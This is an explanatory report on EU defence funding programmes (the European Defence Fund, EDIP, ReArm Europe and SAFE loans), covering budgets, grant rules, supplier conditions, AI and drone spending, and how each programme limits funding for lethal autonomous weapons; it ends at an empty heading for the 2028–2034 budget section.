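# EU defence funding after the European Defence Fund: EDIP, ReArm Europe and SAFE, and the 2028–2034 budget

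## What the European Defence Fund pays for and what it leaves out

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is the European Union's 2021–2027 grant programme for joint defence research and development. The EU has since added the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), which gives grants for producing equipment and buying it jointly, and Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers member states up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wants to fold the EDF into a larger European Competitiveness Fund from 2028.

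### Budget, grants and awards

The EU plans its spending through a multiannual financial framework (MFF), a seven-year budget with a cap for each area. The EDF belongs to the 2021–2027 framework and ends with it. The Commission proposed €13 billion for the fund, but it started with about €8 billion.

Official figures for the fund's budget now range from €7.3 billion to almost €9.5 billion, depending on whether they subtract transfers to other programmes. The higher figure, €9.453 billion, comes from Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the law that set up the fund. It includes €1.5 billion that the EU added in 2024 under the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, a scheme that steers EU money towards critical technologies. According to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund*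 (2025), the fund transferred €400 million to a satellite communications network, €260 million to ammunition production, €10 million to joint purchases and €1.5 billion to EDIP. The EDIP transfer cancelled out the 2024 increase, so Clapp (2025), in *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, treats the increase as money for EDIP rather than for more EDF projects.

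The recipient of a grant keeps the money as long as it does the agreed work, but a loan has to be repaid, normally with interest. All the member states therefore pay for a grant through the EU budget, while a state that takes a loan pays for it itself. Grants also use up a capped budget euro for euro, whereas loans are repaid.

EDF grants go to groups of companies and research organisations, normally at least three from three different countries. The fund can pay the full cost of research, feasibility studies and design work. Its basic share is 20% for a prototype and at most 80% for testing and certification. Projects can earn up to 35 percentage points more by involving smaller companies or by belonging to Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework in which member states develop military capabilities together, so the EU pays no more than 55% of the cost of building a prototype.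 National governments or the companies themselves must cover the rest. According to the European Commission, the portion they must cover rose from about 12% of total project costs in the 2021 calls to 29% in the 2023 calls. Governments often need more than two years to agree how to share it.

Governments have most of their influence at the start of the process. Their representatives, together with Norway's, prepare and vote on a yearly work programme that sets the topics and the budget for each. The Commission then invites proposals, has independent experts with security clearance assess them, and awards the money after the governments' committee has given its opinion. Participants from France, Italy, Germany and Spain dominate the projects, although the Brussels research centre CSDS (2026) finds that smaller states are increasingly active.

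### Why the money stops before production

The regulation defines a development project as one that excludes "the production or use of weapons". A consortium that wants money for a prototype must show that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way. But the letters that defence ministries sign to state this intention do not oblige them to buy anything. Some industry representatives told the Commission they doubted that armed forces would buy their products, even those that met the requirements.

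The European Patrol Corvette, a warship design, is one of the fund's more promising cases. The EDF put €215 million into it over two rounds, and by November 2024 France, Italy, Spain and Greece had formally expressed interest in buying it. Some had set aside procurement money in their national plans. The EDF cannot help pay for the ships.

Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union keeps the cost of military operations off the EU budget, so member states pay for those themselves. The European Defence Fund (EDF) is based on other parts of the treaties, and the preamble to its regulation cites articles on industry and research. The fund's legal purpose is to make European defence companies more competitive and innovative, and armed forces benefit later as customers of those companies.

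That bar does not by itself explain why the EDF stops at the prototype. EDIP pays for production, and the European Parliament's *European Defence Industry Programme and framework of measures* (2025) records that the EDIP proposal rested partly on the same industry article, Article 173(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EU legislators chose to stop at the prototype when they wrote the EDF's rules in 2021, and they could fund production in later programmes without changing the treaties.

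### The rule on autonomous weapons

Article 10(6) of the regulation bars the EDF from funding the development of anything whose use, development or production international law prohibits. It also bars funding to develop lethal autonomous weapons that strike people "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over how the weapon selects and engages them. Selecting means choosing a target, and engaging means attacking it. The fund may still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

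The fund's final rule on lethal autonomous weapons is narrower than the one Parliament proposed. Turek (2024) traces the drafts in *The European Defence Fund*, a legal analysis for the arms-control group Article 36. The Commission's proposal contained no binding rule on autonomy, only a remark in the preamble that eligibility should follow developments in international law. Parliament then proposed to bar funding for lethal autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets. The final text added "the possibility for" before "meaningful human control" and replaced individual targets with strikes against humans.

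Read literally, the final rule allows funding for a weapon that gives an operator the means to intervene, even if the operator seldom uses them. It also allows funding for a weapon that selects and destroys radars or unmanned vehicles on its own. Whether it allows funding for one that does the same to crewed vehicles is less clear, since an attack on a crewed vehicle is in effect an attack on people. The regulation defines neither "meaningful human control" nor "countermeasures", so much depends on how the Commission applies the terms. A developer could argue, for instance, that an automatic gun guarding a base counts as a defensive countermeasure.

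Turek nevertheless sees the regulation as an important precedent. It is, on this account, the first binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons, and all 27 member states voted for it, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. The need for a separate clause also suggests that legislators did not think existing international law settled the matter. The preamble, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, makes the eligibility of new products subject to developments in international law, so a future treaty against certain autonomous weapons could narrow what the fund may support.

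### Ethics screening

Every consortium that applies must also assess the ethics of its project. If the project uses AI, the Commission asks in its forms which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the system supports human decisions, applicants must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process. These questions are broader than the funding ban because they also cover software that only advises a commander.

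Commission staff and independent experts use these answers to screen proposals. They can clear a project, with or without conditions, or send it for a fuller ethics assessment. The Commission must reject any proposal it finds ethically unacceptable. The EDF's precursor for development projects had no ethics review (European Commission, 2020), but evaluators did check that proposals respected international humanitarian law.

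The Commission screened 142 proposals from the 2021–2023 calls and carried out six full assessments. ENAAT (2025), a network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, considers the process opaque and too dependent on applicants' self-reporting. The regulation supports at least part of this criticism, since the Commission's screening starts from the consortium's own description of the risks. The low number of full assessments could mean that few projects raised serious problems or that the screening seldom finds them.

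### The AI Act's military exemption

These conditions matter more because the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not cover military systems. Article 2 exempts AI that is on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the organisation involved is public or private. Amendments in 2026 left this exemption in place. The Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, the stage the EDF funds, though this second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

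*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act justifies the military exemption on the grounds that the treaties leave national security to member states and that defence policy is subject to public international law. ECNL (2022), a civil-society group that works on non-profit law, objected to the draft Act that nobody had defined "military purposes". The treaty provisions on foreign and security policy refer only to decisions or operations "having military or defence implications", the same phrase used in the Article 41(2) budget bar. The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, which limits it somewhat, since a company that sells the same system to police forces or hospitals cannot rely on it for those sales.

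Funding conditions are therefore one of the few ways EU law can limit military AI. They bind only those who seek the funding, and as Turek points out, the EDF rule leaves member states free to develop the same weapons at their own expense.

### What the fund buys in AI and autonomy

The EDF's budget has no separate total for AI. The fund has no fixed share for any technology, according to a statement that IEU Monitoring reproduces, and AI topics enter through the yearly work programmes. Shephard Media's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects* lists four AI projects from the 2021 calls, worth €25.57 million in total. They covered satellite image analysis, cyber defence, a language tool and better AI for military applications.

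In the most recent results, from April 2026, the Commission chose 57 projects from the 2025 calls, with €675 million for development and €332 million for research. Nearly €27 million of this goes to dialogue systems that let people question and instruct an AI in ordinary language while protecting sensitive data, according to the Commission's *EDF 2025 Call Results*.

That is under 3% of the round, but it is a minimum, because projects with other labels also include work on autonomy. AETHER, in the same round, is to design and demonstrate a drone that combines endurance, autonomy and stealth. The European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2025* also sets aside €54 million for cyber topics, including one on the robustness of autonomous military vehicles. The Commission's *From AI to Quantum* (2025) gives the broadest figure, close to €1 billion for drones and counter-drone systems under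 the EDF and its precursor. Much of that will have gone on airframes, sensors and jammers, so it does not measure spending on AI.

Some of these systems are armed. The drones from VANTAGE, a project from the 2024 calls, will carry out surveillance and communications tasks "as well as kinetic strikes" (European Commission, 2025). This is compatible with Article 10(6), which allows armed drones as long as meaningful human control over strikes on people is possible. Ukrainian forces already use surveillance and threat-recognition software from the AI4DEF project and a ground robot from iMUGS that clears mines and evacuates casualties.

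The Commission is again offering about €1 billion for 2026, and the large projects it wants to support include a semi-autonomous vessel (European Commission, *The European Defence Fund in detail*). Applicants submitted a record 612 proposals, 49% more than the year before, and Ukrainian organisations could apply for the first time (The Brussels Times, *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls*, 2026).

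### From research to joint purchases

The EDF works slowly. Its first projects began in early 2023, and none had finished when the Commission evaluated the fund in 2025. Meanwhile, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine created a need for equipment that factories could deliver within months. Between February 2022 and June 2023, European governments made 78% of their defence acquisitions from outside the EU, including 63% from the United States, according to Clapp. They also mostly bought separately, with only 18% of defence investment and procurement done collaboratively in 2021.

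In 2023 the EU responded with two temporary emergency instruments that gave grants for production and procurement, the two stages that the EDF leaves out. The Act in Support of Ammunition Production (ASAP) helped companies pay for extra capacity to make ammunition and missiles. The European Defence Industry Reinforcement through common Procurement Act (EDIRPA) covered part of the cost when member states bought equipment together.

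On 5 March 2024 the Commission adopted the first European Defence Industrial Strategy, calling on member states to invest "more, better, together and European". It proposed EDIP alongside the strategy, and the Council of the EU's *European defence industry programme* describes EDIP as building on ASAP and EDIRPA.

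## The European Defence Industry Programme: grants for production and joint purchases

EDIP has €1.5 billion to spend on production and joint purchases by the end of 2027. This includes €300 million for a separate Ukraine Support Instrument.

### From proposal to law

Parliament and the Council took 21 months to pass the Commission's proposal. Parliament asked for a larger budget but did not get one, according to *EDIP*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw (Maślanka, 2025). In October 2025 the Council, where national governments vote, promised to accept the negotiated text. Parliament approved it on 25 November by 457 votes to 148, with 33 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 8 December. It entered into force on 30 December, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes in *EDIP takes force*.

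The 2023 instrument for ammunition production had expired six months earlier, and the one for joint purchases had one day left. To bridge the gap, the *EDIP Regulation* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025) lets the Commission fund projects that began as early as 5 March 2024, the day it proposed the regulation, provided they are still under way when it signs the grant.

### Grants for factories and joint orders

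At least 30% of the main programme's €1.2 billion must go to production. Companies can use the money for new or larger production lines, machine tools, stocks of parts, or spare capacity held ready for a surge in orders. They can also use it to start manufacturing products that the EU helped to develop, such as EDF prototypes. The preamble justifies these grants on the grounds that governments are almost the only customers for weapons, so companies seldom invest before they have firm orders.

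The EU normally pays up to 35% of a production project's eligible costs. It can pay up to 50% if most of the recipients are small or medium-sized companies and the project meets a further condition, such as building a new plant. If the project makes a profit, the Commission can reclaim a share in proportion to what it paid.

At least 15% of the main programme must support common procurement, in which at least three countries, two of them EU members, appoint an agent to buy for all of them. The EU gives these countries a grant as an incentive to cooperate, which they receive as they reach agreed milestones. The grant can equal up to 15% of the contract's estimated value, or 25% in certain cases, for example if the order includes extra units for Ukraine or Moldova. The regulation forbids the EU to pay for buying or maintaining the military equipment itself, because EDIP cannot cover costs that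 arise from the EU's common foreign and security policy.

The Fund Accelerating Defence Supply Chains Transformation (FAST) may invest in or lend to smaller companies that struggle to raise money. To qualify, a company must make defence products or supply those who do, or have plans to start doing either soon.

Every project under the Ukraine Support Instrument must involve the Ukrainian state or a company established and run in Ukraine. The terms are more generous than in the main programme, as the EU can pay the full cost of expanding production and up to 25% of the value of any joint purchase. The instrument can also receive revenue from immobilised Russian state assets. Ukraine itself can receive funding only once it has a financing agreement in force with the Commission that covers audits and fraud controls.

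As with the EDF, a committee of member states votes on the Commission's work programmes. Under EDIP, it also votes on the production grants. If the committee gives no opinion, the Commission cannot go ahead.

### Joint programmes and projects of common interest

European countries usually set up joint weapons programmes case by case, which causes delays and cost overruns, according to the regulation's preamble. EDIP offers them a ready-made legal form, the Structure for European Armament Programme (SEAP). Three or more countries, including at least two EU members, can set up a SEAP to develop, buy or maintain equipment together until it leaves service.

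A SEAP is a legal person that can own the equipment, which can make the purchase exempt from value added tax. It writes its own procurement rules and can issue bonds if all its members agree, but the EU is not liable for that debt. Joint purchases through a SEAP qualify for the 25% rate.

European Defence Projects of Common Interest are larger undertakings that require at least four member states. The Council chooses them by qualified majority from the Commission's proposals, so no single government can block a project. The EU can cover up to the full eligible cost, but it can pay only the participating countries or their SEAP. Companies benefit through contracts with these recipients.

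EDIP also provides for a catalogue of European and Ukrainian defence products, and for shared stocks from which countries can buy or borrow quickly.

### Powers in a supply crisis

The regulation gives the Commission new powers over companies if shortages threaten defence production. The Council must first declare a supply crisis, by qualified majority and for an initial period of up to 12 months. The Commission can then order a company to prioritise making civilian goods that weapons manufacturers need, such as electronic components. The Commission needs the consent of the countries where the company has its factory and its management. A company that deliberately ignores the order risks penalties of up to 1.5% of its average daily turnover for each working day.

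For weapons themselves, the Commission can only make requests, which companies may refuse. But the Council can activate other measures to address a shortage of defence products, including one that treats a product certified by one member state as certified in all of them.

According to Maślanka, smaller member states supported the stronger role for the Commission because they feared larger countries would outcompete them for scarce parts. The main opponents were large defence companies from the biggest states.

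### The dispute over foreign components

Governments also argued over how much foreign content a product could have and still qualify for EU money. France and Italy, with German support, wanted strict limits so that the programme would strengthen European industry. Parliament wanted at least 70% of the value of components to come from the EU, Norway or Ukraine. Poland, a large buyer of American and South Korean weapons, pressed for more flexible rules on ammunition and missiles.

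The final text requires at least 65% of the cost of a product's components to come from the EU or associated countries, meaning European Economic Area members such as Norway. The calculation excludes raw materials. For projects under the Ukraine Support Instrument, Ukrainian components count towards the 65%. No component may come from a country that acts against the EU's security and defence interests.

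The regulation also requires the company to have design authority over the product. The company must be able to define, adapt and develop the design without restrictions from a country outside the programme, and must have the legal right to replace or remove any component that such a country restricts. A missile with 90% European parts could still fail to qualify if its maker needed American permission to change the guidance system.

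The exception for ammunition and missiles reflects Poland's influence. Producers of these weapons can receive production grants before they have design authority if the foreign government or company that holds it makes a binding commitment to transfer it by the end of 2033. A European factory that makes a missile under foreign licence could receive EU money years before it controls the design. The rules for joint purchases also make some allowance for existing supply chains. A subcontractor based outside the EU and its associated countries can do between 15% and 35% of the work by value if it already had a contract with the main supplier for the product before EDIP took effect.

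Supporters of buying European got most of what they asked for in the general rule, and countries that depend on foreign missiles got time to adjust.

### The 2026–2027 work programme

On 30 March 2026 the Commission adopted a work programme for the whole budget. The table uses the amounts in the European Commission's *EDIP* (2026). The last line before the total is what remains after subtracting those amounts from €1.5 billion.

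| Purpose | € million |
|---|---|
| Production in the EU and Norway | over 440 |
| Production with Ukraine (Ukraine Support Instrument) | 260 |
| Projects of common interest | 325 |
| Joint procurement | 240 |
| Equity through FAST | 100 |
| BraveTech EU (Ukraine Support Instrument) | 35.3 |
| Other lines and administration | just under 100 |
| **Total** | **1,500** |

The two production lines together come to the "more than €700 million" that the Commission advertises. BraveTech EU is a new innovation programme for Ukrainian and EU companies, particularly start-ups, working on urgent problems of the Ukrainian armed forces. The Instituto de Fomento Murcia's *EDIP 2026–2027 Work Programme* (2026), a notice from a Spanish regional development agency, lists support for SEAPs and joint testing of ammunition among the smaller lines and gives the total in the Commission's decision as €1.47 billion.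 Administrative costs may explain the difference, since the regulation allows up to 3.5% of the budget for them.

The regulation allows up to 25% of the main programme's own €1.2 billion budget, or €300 million, to go to projects of common interest. The €325 million for these projects is €25 million above that limit. Contributions from outside the budget, for instance from Norway, could cover the difference, but the Commission does not explain it in its announcement.

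Joint procurement grants are capped at €20 million per project, which is 2% of the price of a €1 billion order. A grant of this size could cover much of the extra administrative cost of buying together, but it is unlikely to change which weapon a government chooses.

The first call, for explosives, propellant powder and other energetic components of munitions, closed on 16 June 2026. Companies submitted 83 proposals for a little over €165 million in funding, according to the European Commission's *First EDIP Call closes and receives high number of proposals* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU prepares €165m defence boost to modernise munitions production lines* (2026) reports that total investment could reach €470 million with the companies' own contributions. This fits the basic funding rate of 35%. It is unclear whether the Commission has chosen the winners yet. The joint procurement calls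 were due to open in October, according to ISC Defence Intelligence's *EU Launches First Ammunition Joint Procurement Call Under €1.5B EDIP Programme* (2026).

### Money for drones and AI

The regulation's funding rules cover anything on the EU's list of defence-related products, which includes unmanned aircraft and military software. They don't mention artificial intelligence or drones by name, and they mention automation only as a way to modernise factories.

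Companies can apply for production money for both drone and counter-drone systems under the work programme, according to the European Commission's *EDIP Work Programme adopted* (2026). Counter-drone systems also have their own joint procurement topic. The call text in EU Funding Assistance's *Counter-drone systems* refers to integrated systems, such as short-range air defence, and to refilling depleted stocks.

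The clearest amount for drones is €80 million for EU and Ukrainian companies to produce unmanned and counter-unmanned systems. The grants website fundsforNGOs lists the call, with a deadline of 16 February 2027 and a maximum of €10 million per project. The call's terms match those of the Ukraine Support Instrument, so the money probably comes from there. If so, it is about 5% of EDIP's budget. Drones' total share is probably higher, because the general production calls, joint procurement and BraveTech EU can all fund them too.

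Spending on AI is harder to trace because the Commission gives no figure for it in either announcement of the work programme. The programme can still fund AI as part of a larger product, for example in software that helps a counter-drone system recognise its targets, and the cost would then appear under air defence or drones.

### The limit on autonomous weapons

Like the EDF, EDIP restricts funding for autonomous weapons, but its wording differs. Articles 10 and 27 bar funding for lethal autonomous systems if they operate outside a "responsible chain of human command and control" or if armed forces cannot use them in compliance with international humanitarian law. They also exclude cluster munitions and any product that international law prohibits.

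The EDF requires that a person can exercise meaningful control when a weapon selects and attacks human targets, whereas EDIP requires that the weapon remain within a responsible chain of command. The EDF could not fund the development of a drone that, once launched, finds and attacks people with no possibility of human intervention. EDIP might fund its production, on the argument that the drone stays within the chain of command because a commander answers for the launch. EDIP's condition on humanitarian law may not prevent this either, since it excludes only systems that have no lawful use, and such a drone might be lawful on a battlefield without civilians.

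EDIP's rule is wider in other respects, because it has no exception for defensive countermeasures and is not limited to strikes against humans. The regulation does not define "lethal autonomous systems" or "responsible chain", so how much this matters depends on how those terms are interpreted.

Weapons developed with EDF money have already had to meet the EDF's conditions. EDIP can also pay to produce weapons that governments or companies developed at their own expense, and for those, EDIP's looser test may be the only EU funding condition on autonomy. EDIP's award criteria also don't include an ethics assessment like the EDF's.

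### Whether €1.5 billion is enough

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed in a joint statement that EDIP should have more money, and they want FAST to reach at least €150 million. They also agreed that the fees non-EU countries pay to take part in SAFE should go to EDIP. Member states can also contribute money, including unspent funds from the EU's pandemic recovery programme.

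The small budget for joint procurement supports the criticism. Its €240 million is enough for only twelve grants of the maximum size across all the types of equipment the programme covers, while SAFE can lend a hundred times EDIP's entire budget.

Maślanka nevertheless considers EDIP a step forward, because its measures are comprehensive and can serve as a basis for similar instruments in the 2028–2034 budget. This argument is reasonable for the SEAPs and the crisis powers, which cost the EU little and could outlast a small budget, but it is weaker for the grants. The 83 proposals in the first call suggest that companies want help with production, but joint procurement can be tested only if governments agree on what to buy, and they have little time to do so before the funding period ends in December 2027.

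## ReArm Europe and the SAFE loans

Parliament and the Council were still negotiating EDIP when the Commission put a much larger plan to EU leaders on 6 March 2025. The Commission called it ReArm Europe, later Readiness 2030, and expected it to make up to €800 billion available for defence. Very little of this comes from the EU budget. National governments are to spend most of it themselves, and they must repay the part that the EU lends them.

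### Where the €800 billion comes from

The total combines an estimated €650 billion in extra national spending with €150 billion in SAFE loans. The Stability and Growth Pact, the EU's rules on deficits and debt, limits how fast governments may raise spending, but a "national escape clause" lets a country exceed its limit in exceptional circumstances. The Commission offered to apply the clause to defence for four years, for up to 1.5% of a country's economic output a year. The €650 billion is its estimate of how much more governments could then spend. The EU economy is about €18 trillion, so spending the full 1.5% from the first year would add over €1 trillion over the four years. The estimate therefore assumes a gradual increase.

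The clause doesn't provide any money, so a government that uses it will usually have to borrow. Each government decides for itself what to buy, and doesn't have to buy European products, buy jointly or spend anything on AI. If governments decide that they can't afford more debt, part of the €650 billion will never be spent.

The plan has three other parts, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* (2025). Member states get incentives to spend EU regional development money on defence, and the Commission hopes to attract private capital through more integrated financial markets and through the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. These three parts do not count towards the €800 billion.

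### AI and drones in the White Paper

The European Commission's *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030* (2025), published on the same day as the SAFE proposal, makes the military case for the plan. It lists seven areas in which European forces lack equipment. One is drones and counter-drone systems, including autonomous land and sea vehicles. Another groups military AI with quantum computing, cyber and electronic warfare (jamming and protecting radio and radar signals). The White Paper sets no budget for either area.

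A follow-up roadmap in October 2025 asked member states to form "capability coalitions" to develop and buy equipment together in nine areas. *Commission and High Representative present new Defence Roadmap*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), again lists a coalition for drones and another for cyber, AI and electronic warfare.

The Commission also proposed changes to existing EU programmes in April 2025, and the EU adopted them at the end of that year. The changes opened parts of Horizon Europe, the EU's otherwise civilian research programme, and of Digital Europe, which helps pay for AI and computing facilities, to technology with both civil and military uses. This lets companies that work on military AI take part in some of these programmes, but it doesn't reserve money or computing time for them.

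### How a SAFE loan works

SAFE is the part of the plan in which the EU itself raises the money. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025), the Commission borrows on the capital markets and lends the proceeds to member states that apply. The EU budget's "headroom" backs the loans, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. Headroom is the gap between the most the EU may collect from its members and the most it plans to pay out. If a borrower failed to repay, the EU could ask all 27 members for more money, up to the size of that gap, so countries that took no loan carry some of the risk.

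Countries had until 30 November 2025 to apply in the first round. Each had to submit a defence investment plan describing what it wanted to buy, the estimated cost, any Ukrainian involvement and how it would comply with the supplier rules. The Commission checks the plan and proposes a loan, and the Council decides, normally within four weeks. Parliament has no vote and receives only an annual report.

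Once the Council approves the loan, the country signs an agreement with the Commission and can receive up to 15% in advance. It can request further instalments twice a year if it shows progress on its plan. The Commission can suspend payments if the evidence is unsatisfactory, and it can't approve payments after 2030.

A loan can run for up to 45 years, and borrowers may get a 10-year grace period on the principal. A country that signed in 2026 on those terms would start repaying the principal in 2036 and finish in 2071. To limit the risk, the EU caps the three largest borrowers' combined share at 60% of the €150 billion.

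In principle, countries must use the money for common procurement. At least two countries have to take part, one of them a SAFE borrower and the other a member state, Ukraine or a European Economic Area country such as Norway. EDIP is stricter and requires three. SAFE purchases are exempt from value added tax, and governments can negotiate with suppliers without first publishing a contract notice.

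Until 30 May 2026, a country could also sign a contract to buy alone if it actively tried to bring in others. Joint contracts that predate SAFE can still qualify if they meet its conditions, so some loans may pay for equipment that governments had already decided to buy.

### Small drones, large drones and AI

The regulation divides equipment into two categories. The main difference is that only category two requires design authority.

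| | Category one | Category two |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Small drones (NATO class 1, under 150 kg) and systems against them | Larger drones (NATO classes 2 and 3) and systems against them |
| Other equipment | Ammunition and missiles, artillery, ground combat, infrastructure protection, cyber, military mobility | Air and missile defence, naval systems, strategic enablers such as airlift, protection of space assets, AI, electronic warfare |
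| Components from outside the EU, the European Economic Area and Ukraine | At most 35% of component costs | At most 35% of component costs |
| Design authority | Not required | Required |

According to the preamble, the stricter test is for products whose technology is not widely available in the EU and would be hard to replace on a large scale. EDIP is stricter in this respect because it doesn't limit the test to such products.

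In a hypothetical case, a company in the EU builds a large surveillance drone with €10 million worth of components, of which at most €3.5 million can come from outside the eligible countries. The company spends €3 million outside them, including €200,000 on software from an American supplier that lets the drone navigate and pick out objects on its own. The drone passes the component rule, but it fails the design authority test if the licence forbids the company to alter or replace the software without the supplier's permission, even though the software accounts for only 2% of the component costs.

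Foreign software doesn't by itself disqualify the drone. The company could keep the software if it had the legal right to replace it with another product. The regulation sets no time limit for doing so, and replacing software that controls a drone's behaviour could require months of new testing.

If the company put the same software in a 20 kg drone, the drone would fall into category one and would not need to pass the design authority test. The supplier rules might not cover the software either. They require contractors and important subcontractors to be based in the eligible countries and, in most cases, to be free of outside control. But a subcontractor counts as important only if it provides a critical input, receives at least 15% of the contract's value and needs access to classified information. A software firm with a 2% share would not meet that definition. The 35% limit and the ban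 on components from countries that act against the EU's security interests would still apply.

AI, however, is in category two, so a government that bought the software separately would probably have to apply the stricter test. The regulation has no specific rule for classifying a small drone whose main selling point is its AI. Because the categories refer to the product being bought, the most natural reading is that it still counts as a small drone. On that reading, armed forces could end up with many small drones whose software they can't modify without foreign permission.

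### Loans approved by December 2026

The Council approved loans for 18 countries between 11 February and 10 April 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *What is Security Action for Europe (SAFE)?*. Poland is by far the largest borrower. The Commission's tentative allocation of September 2025 gave it €43.7 billion, almost three times what France is now receiving.

Hungary's loan was the last to be approved in the first SAFE round. The Commission had provisionally set aside €16.2 billion for the country but approved a loan of €5.4 billion in October 2026 (Euronews, *Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan approved as EU wraps first SAFE round*, 2026). The €10.8 billion difference is about half of the money left over from the round.

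France received its first SAFE payment, €2.3 billion, on 4 December 2026. This was the 15% advance on a loan of €15 billion, according to the European Commission's *France receives first €2.3 billion payment under SAFE defence instrument* (2026). Advances show that lending has begun, but not how much equipment the loans have paid for.

In late October the Commission offered the remaining €21.3 billion to all member states. It asked them to prioritise air and missile defence, drones and counter-drone systems, and ammunition and missiles, and encouraged them to buy jointly with Ukraine (The Brussels Times' *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine* (2026)).

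Nine countries (Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia) requested just over €12.1 billion of this. About a quarter would go to cooperation with Ukraine, including donations, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan* (2026). On 2 December the Commission promised a provisional allocation within two weeks. Even if it grants every request in full, about €9 billion will remain. The Council has until 30 June 2027 to approve loans.

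### How much goes to AI

Nobody outside the governments and EU institutions involved can say how much SAFE money will go to AI or autonomous systems. The official loan announcements don't identify any such purchases, and the Council's overview gives each country's maximum loan without a breakdown by type of equipment. The regulation doesn't require governments to publish their investment plans, and it provides a secure system for exchanging the classified parts.

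Even if the plans were published in full, they would still give an incomplete picture of AI funding. AI shares an entry in category two with electronic warfare, and, as with EDIP, AI inside a larger product could be listed under drones or air defence.

### No limit on autonomous weapons

SAFE has no rule on autonomous weapons. Its preamble leaves in place any international law that bans particular weapons, but no treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such. The Commission checks whether a plan meets the rules on joint buying and suppliers, and none of those rules mentions human control.

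A member state could therefore use a SAFE loan to buy an autonomous weapon whose development the EDF could not have funded. It would still have to comply with its own laws and with international humanitarian law. If it also wanted an EDIP grant for the same purchase, the weapon would have to meet EDIP's condition on responsible command.

SAFE already sets detailed conditions on the origin of components and the ownership of suppliers, even though one can argue that a loan needs fewer conditions than a grant because the borrowing country eventually pays for the weapon. The Council could have added a condition on human control in the same way. All the member states had accepted such a condition for the EDF in 2021.

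### Parliament's court case

SAFE took ten weeks to become law, compared with 21 months for EDIP. The Commission based it on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council act without Parliament in an emergency. The Commission also skipped the usual public consultation and impact assessment, citing urgency.

Parliament took the Council to the EU's Court of Justice in August 2025. It argues that SAFE is industrial policy and belongs under Article 173, the industry article, which would have given Parliament a vote. EDIP rests partly on the same article. Parliament also says the Council failed to justify its choice of legal basis properly, according to *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), a note from the Council's lawyers.

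The Commission replies that Europe's security worsened suddenly in early 2025 and that the cost of rearming threatens national finances. It considers this the kind of exceptional event that Article 122 covers. It points out that the Council used the same article during the COVID-19 pandemic for SURE, a loan scheme that helped governments protect jobs.

Parliament's argument has some force because SAFE, much like EDIP, aims to expand factories and make equipment more compatible. But SAFE is temporary and helps governments with a sudden expense. Chieze, in *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, expects the Court to uphold it but notes that emergency procedures are becoming normal. The constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2025) traces the same trend to the pandemic and the energy crisis.

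A ruling against the Council would probably not stop the loans. Parliament asked the Court to keep SAFE's effects in place if it annuls the regulation. The defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, told an MEP in May 2026 that annulment would not automatically suspend SAFE, and spoke of keeping its effects until a new law replaces it (Bonini 2026, *Kubilius*). The Court would decide this, as it can keep an annulled act in force for a time. Parliament would vote on the replacement and could use that vote to ask for a limit on autonomous weapons, as it did with the EDF. The case was still pending in May 2026, and no judgment has been reported since.

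### Added debt

Both main parts of ReArm Europe add to national debt. The SAFE regulation states that rearmament is likely to have "a major impact on Member States' public finances".

The Commission answers that countries have to rearm anyway and that SAFE makes it cheaper. In its proposal, it warns that uncoordinated buying would drive up prices and crowd out countries with less money to spend, and it expects joint orders to lower costs. The loans also spread the expense over decades, although much of the equipment, especially small drones, will be out of service long before a 45-year loan ends.

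The loans save interest only for countries that pay more than the EU to borrow. Germany, which can borrow cheaply on its own, didn't apply. Money went unclaimed in both rounds, which suggests that even favourable loans have limited appeal to governments that already have heavy debts or can't find enough eligible projects.

### Terms for Britain and Canada

Only member states can borrow under SAFE, but countries with a security and defence partnership with the EU, including Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, can join a purchase as buyers. EUR-Lex's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE instrument)* explains that they need a further agreement for their companies to be treated like EU suppliers. That agreement must set any payment the country makes to the EU, the permitted share of components from that country and the rules on design restrictions.

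Canada concluded such an agreement in June 2026. Britain's talks broke down in November 2025 because the two sides could not agree on how much Britain should pay. The Council's overview from June 2026 still lists Britain only as a country that may join purchases, so British components count towards the 35% limit. A British-owned company based in the EU can still take part if it passes an investment screening or provides security guarantees.

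Critics of these terms can point out that Britain has one of Europe's largest defence industries and that many European weapons already contain British parts. The EU replies that the regulation requires "a fair balance" between what an outside country pays and what its companies gain. Otherwise British companies could profit from orders that EU members finance and guarantee. The 35% allowance reduces the effect on existing supply chains, but it helps less for British firms that control the design of category two equipment, because an EU contractor that uses their technology needs the right to change or replace it, however small their share of the cost.

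## Defence in the proposed 2028–2034 budget

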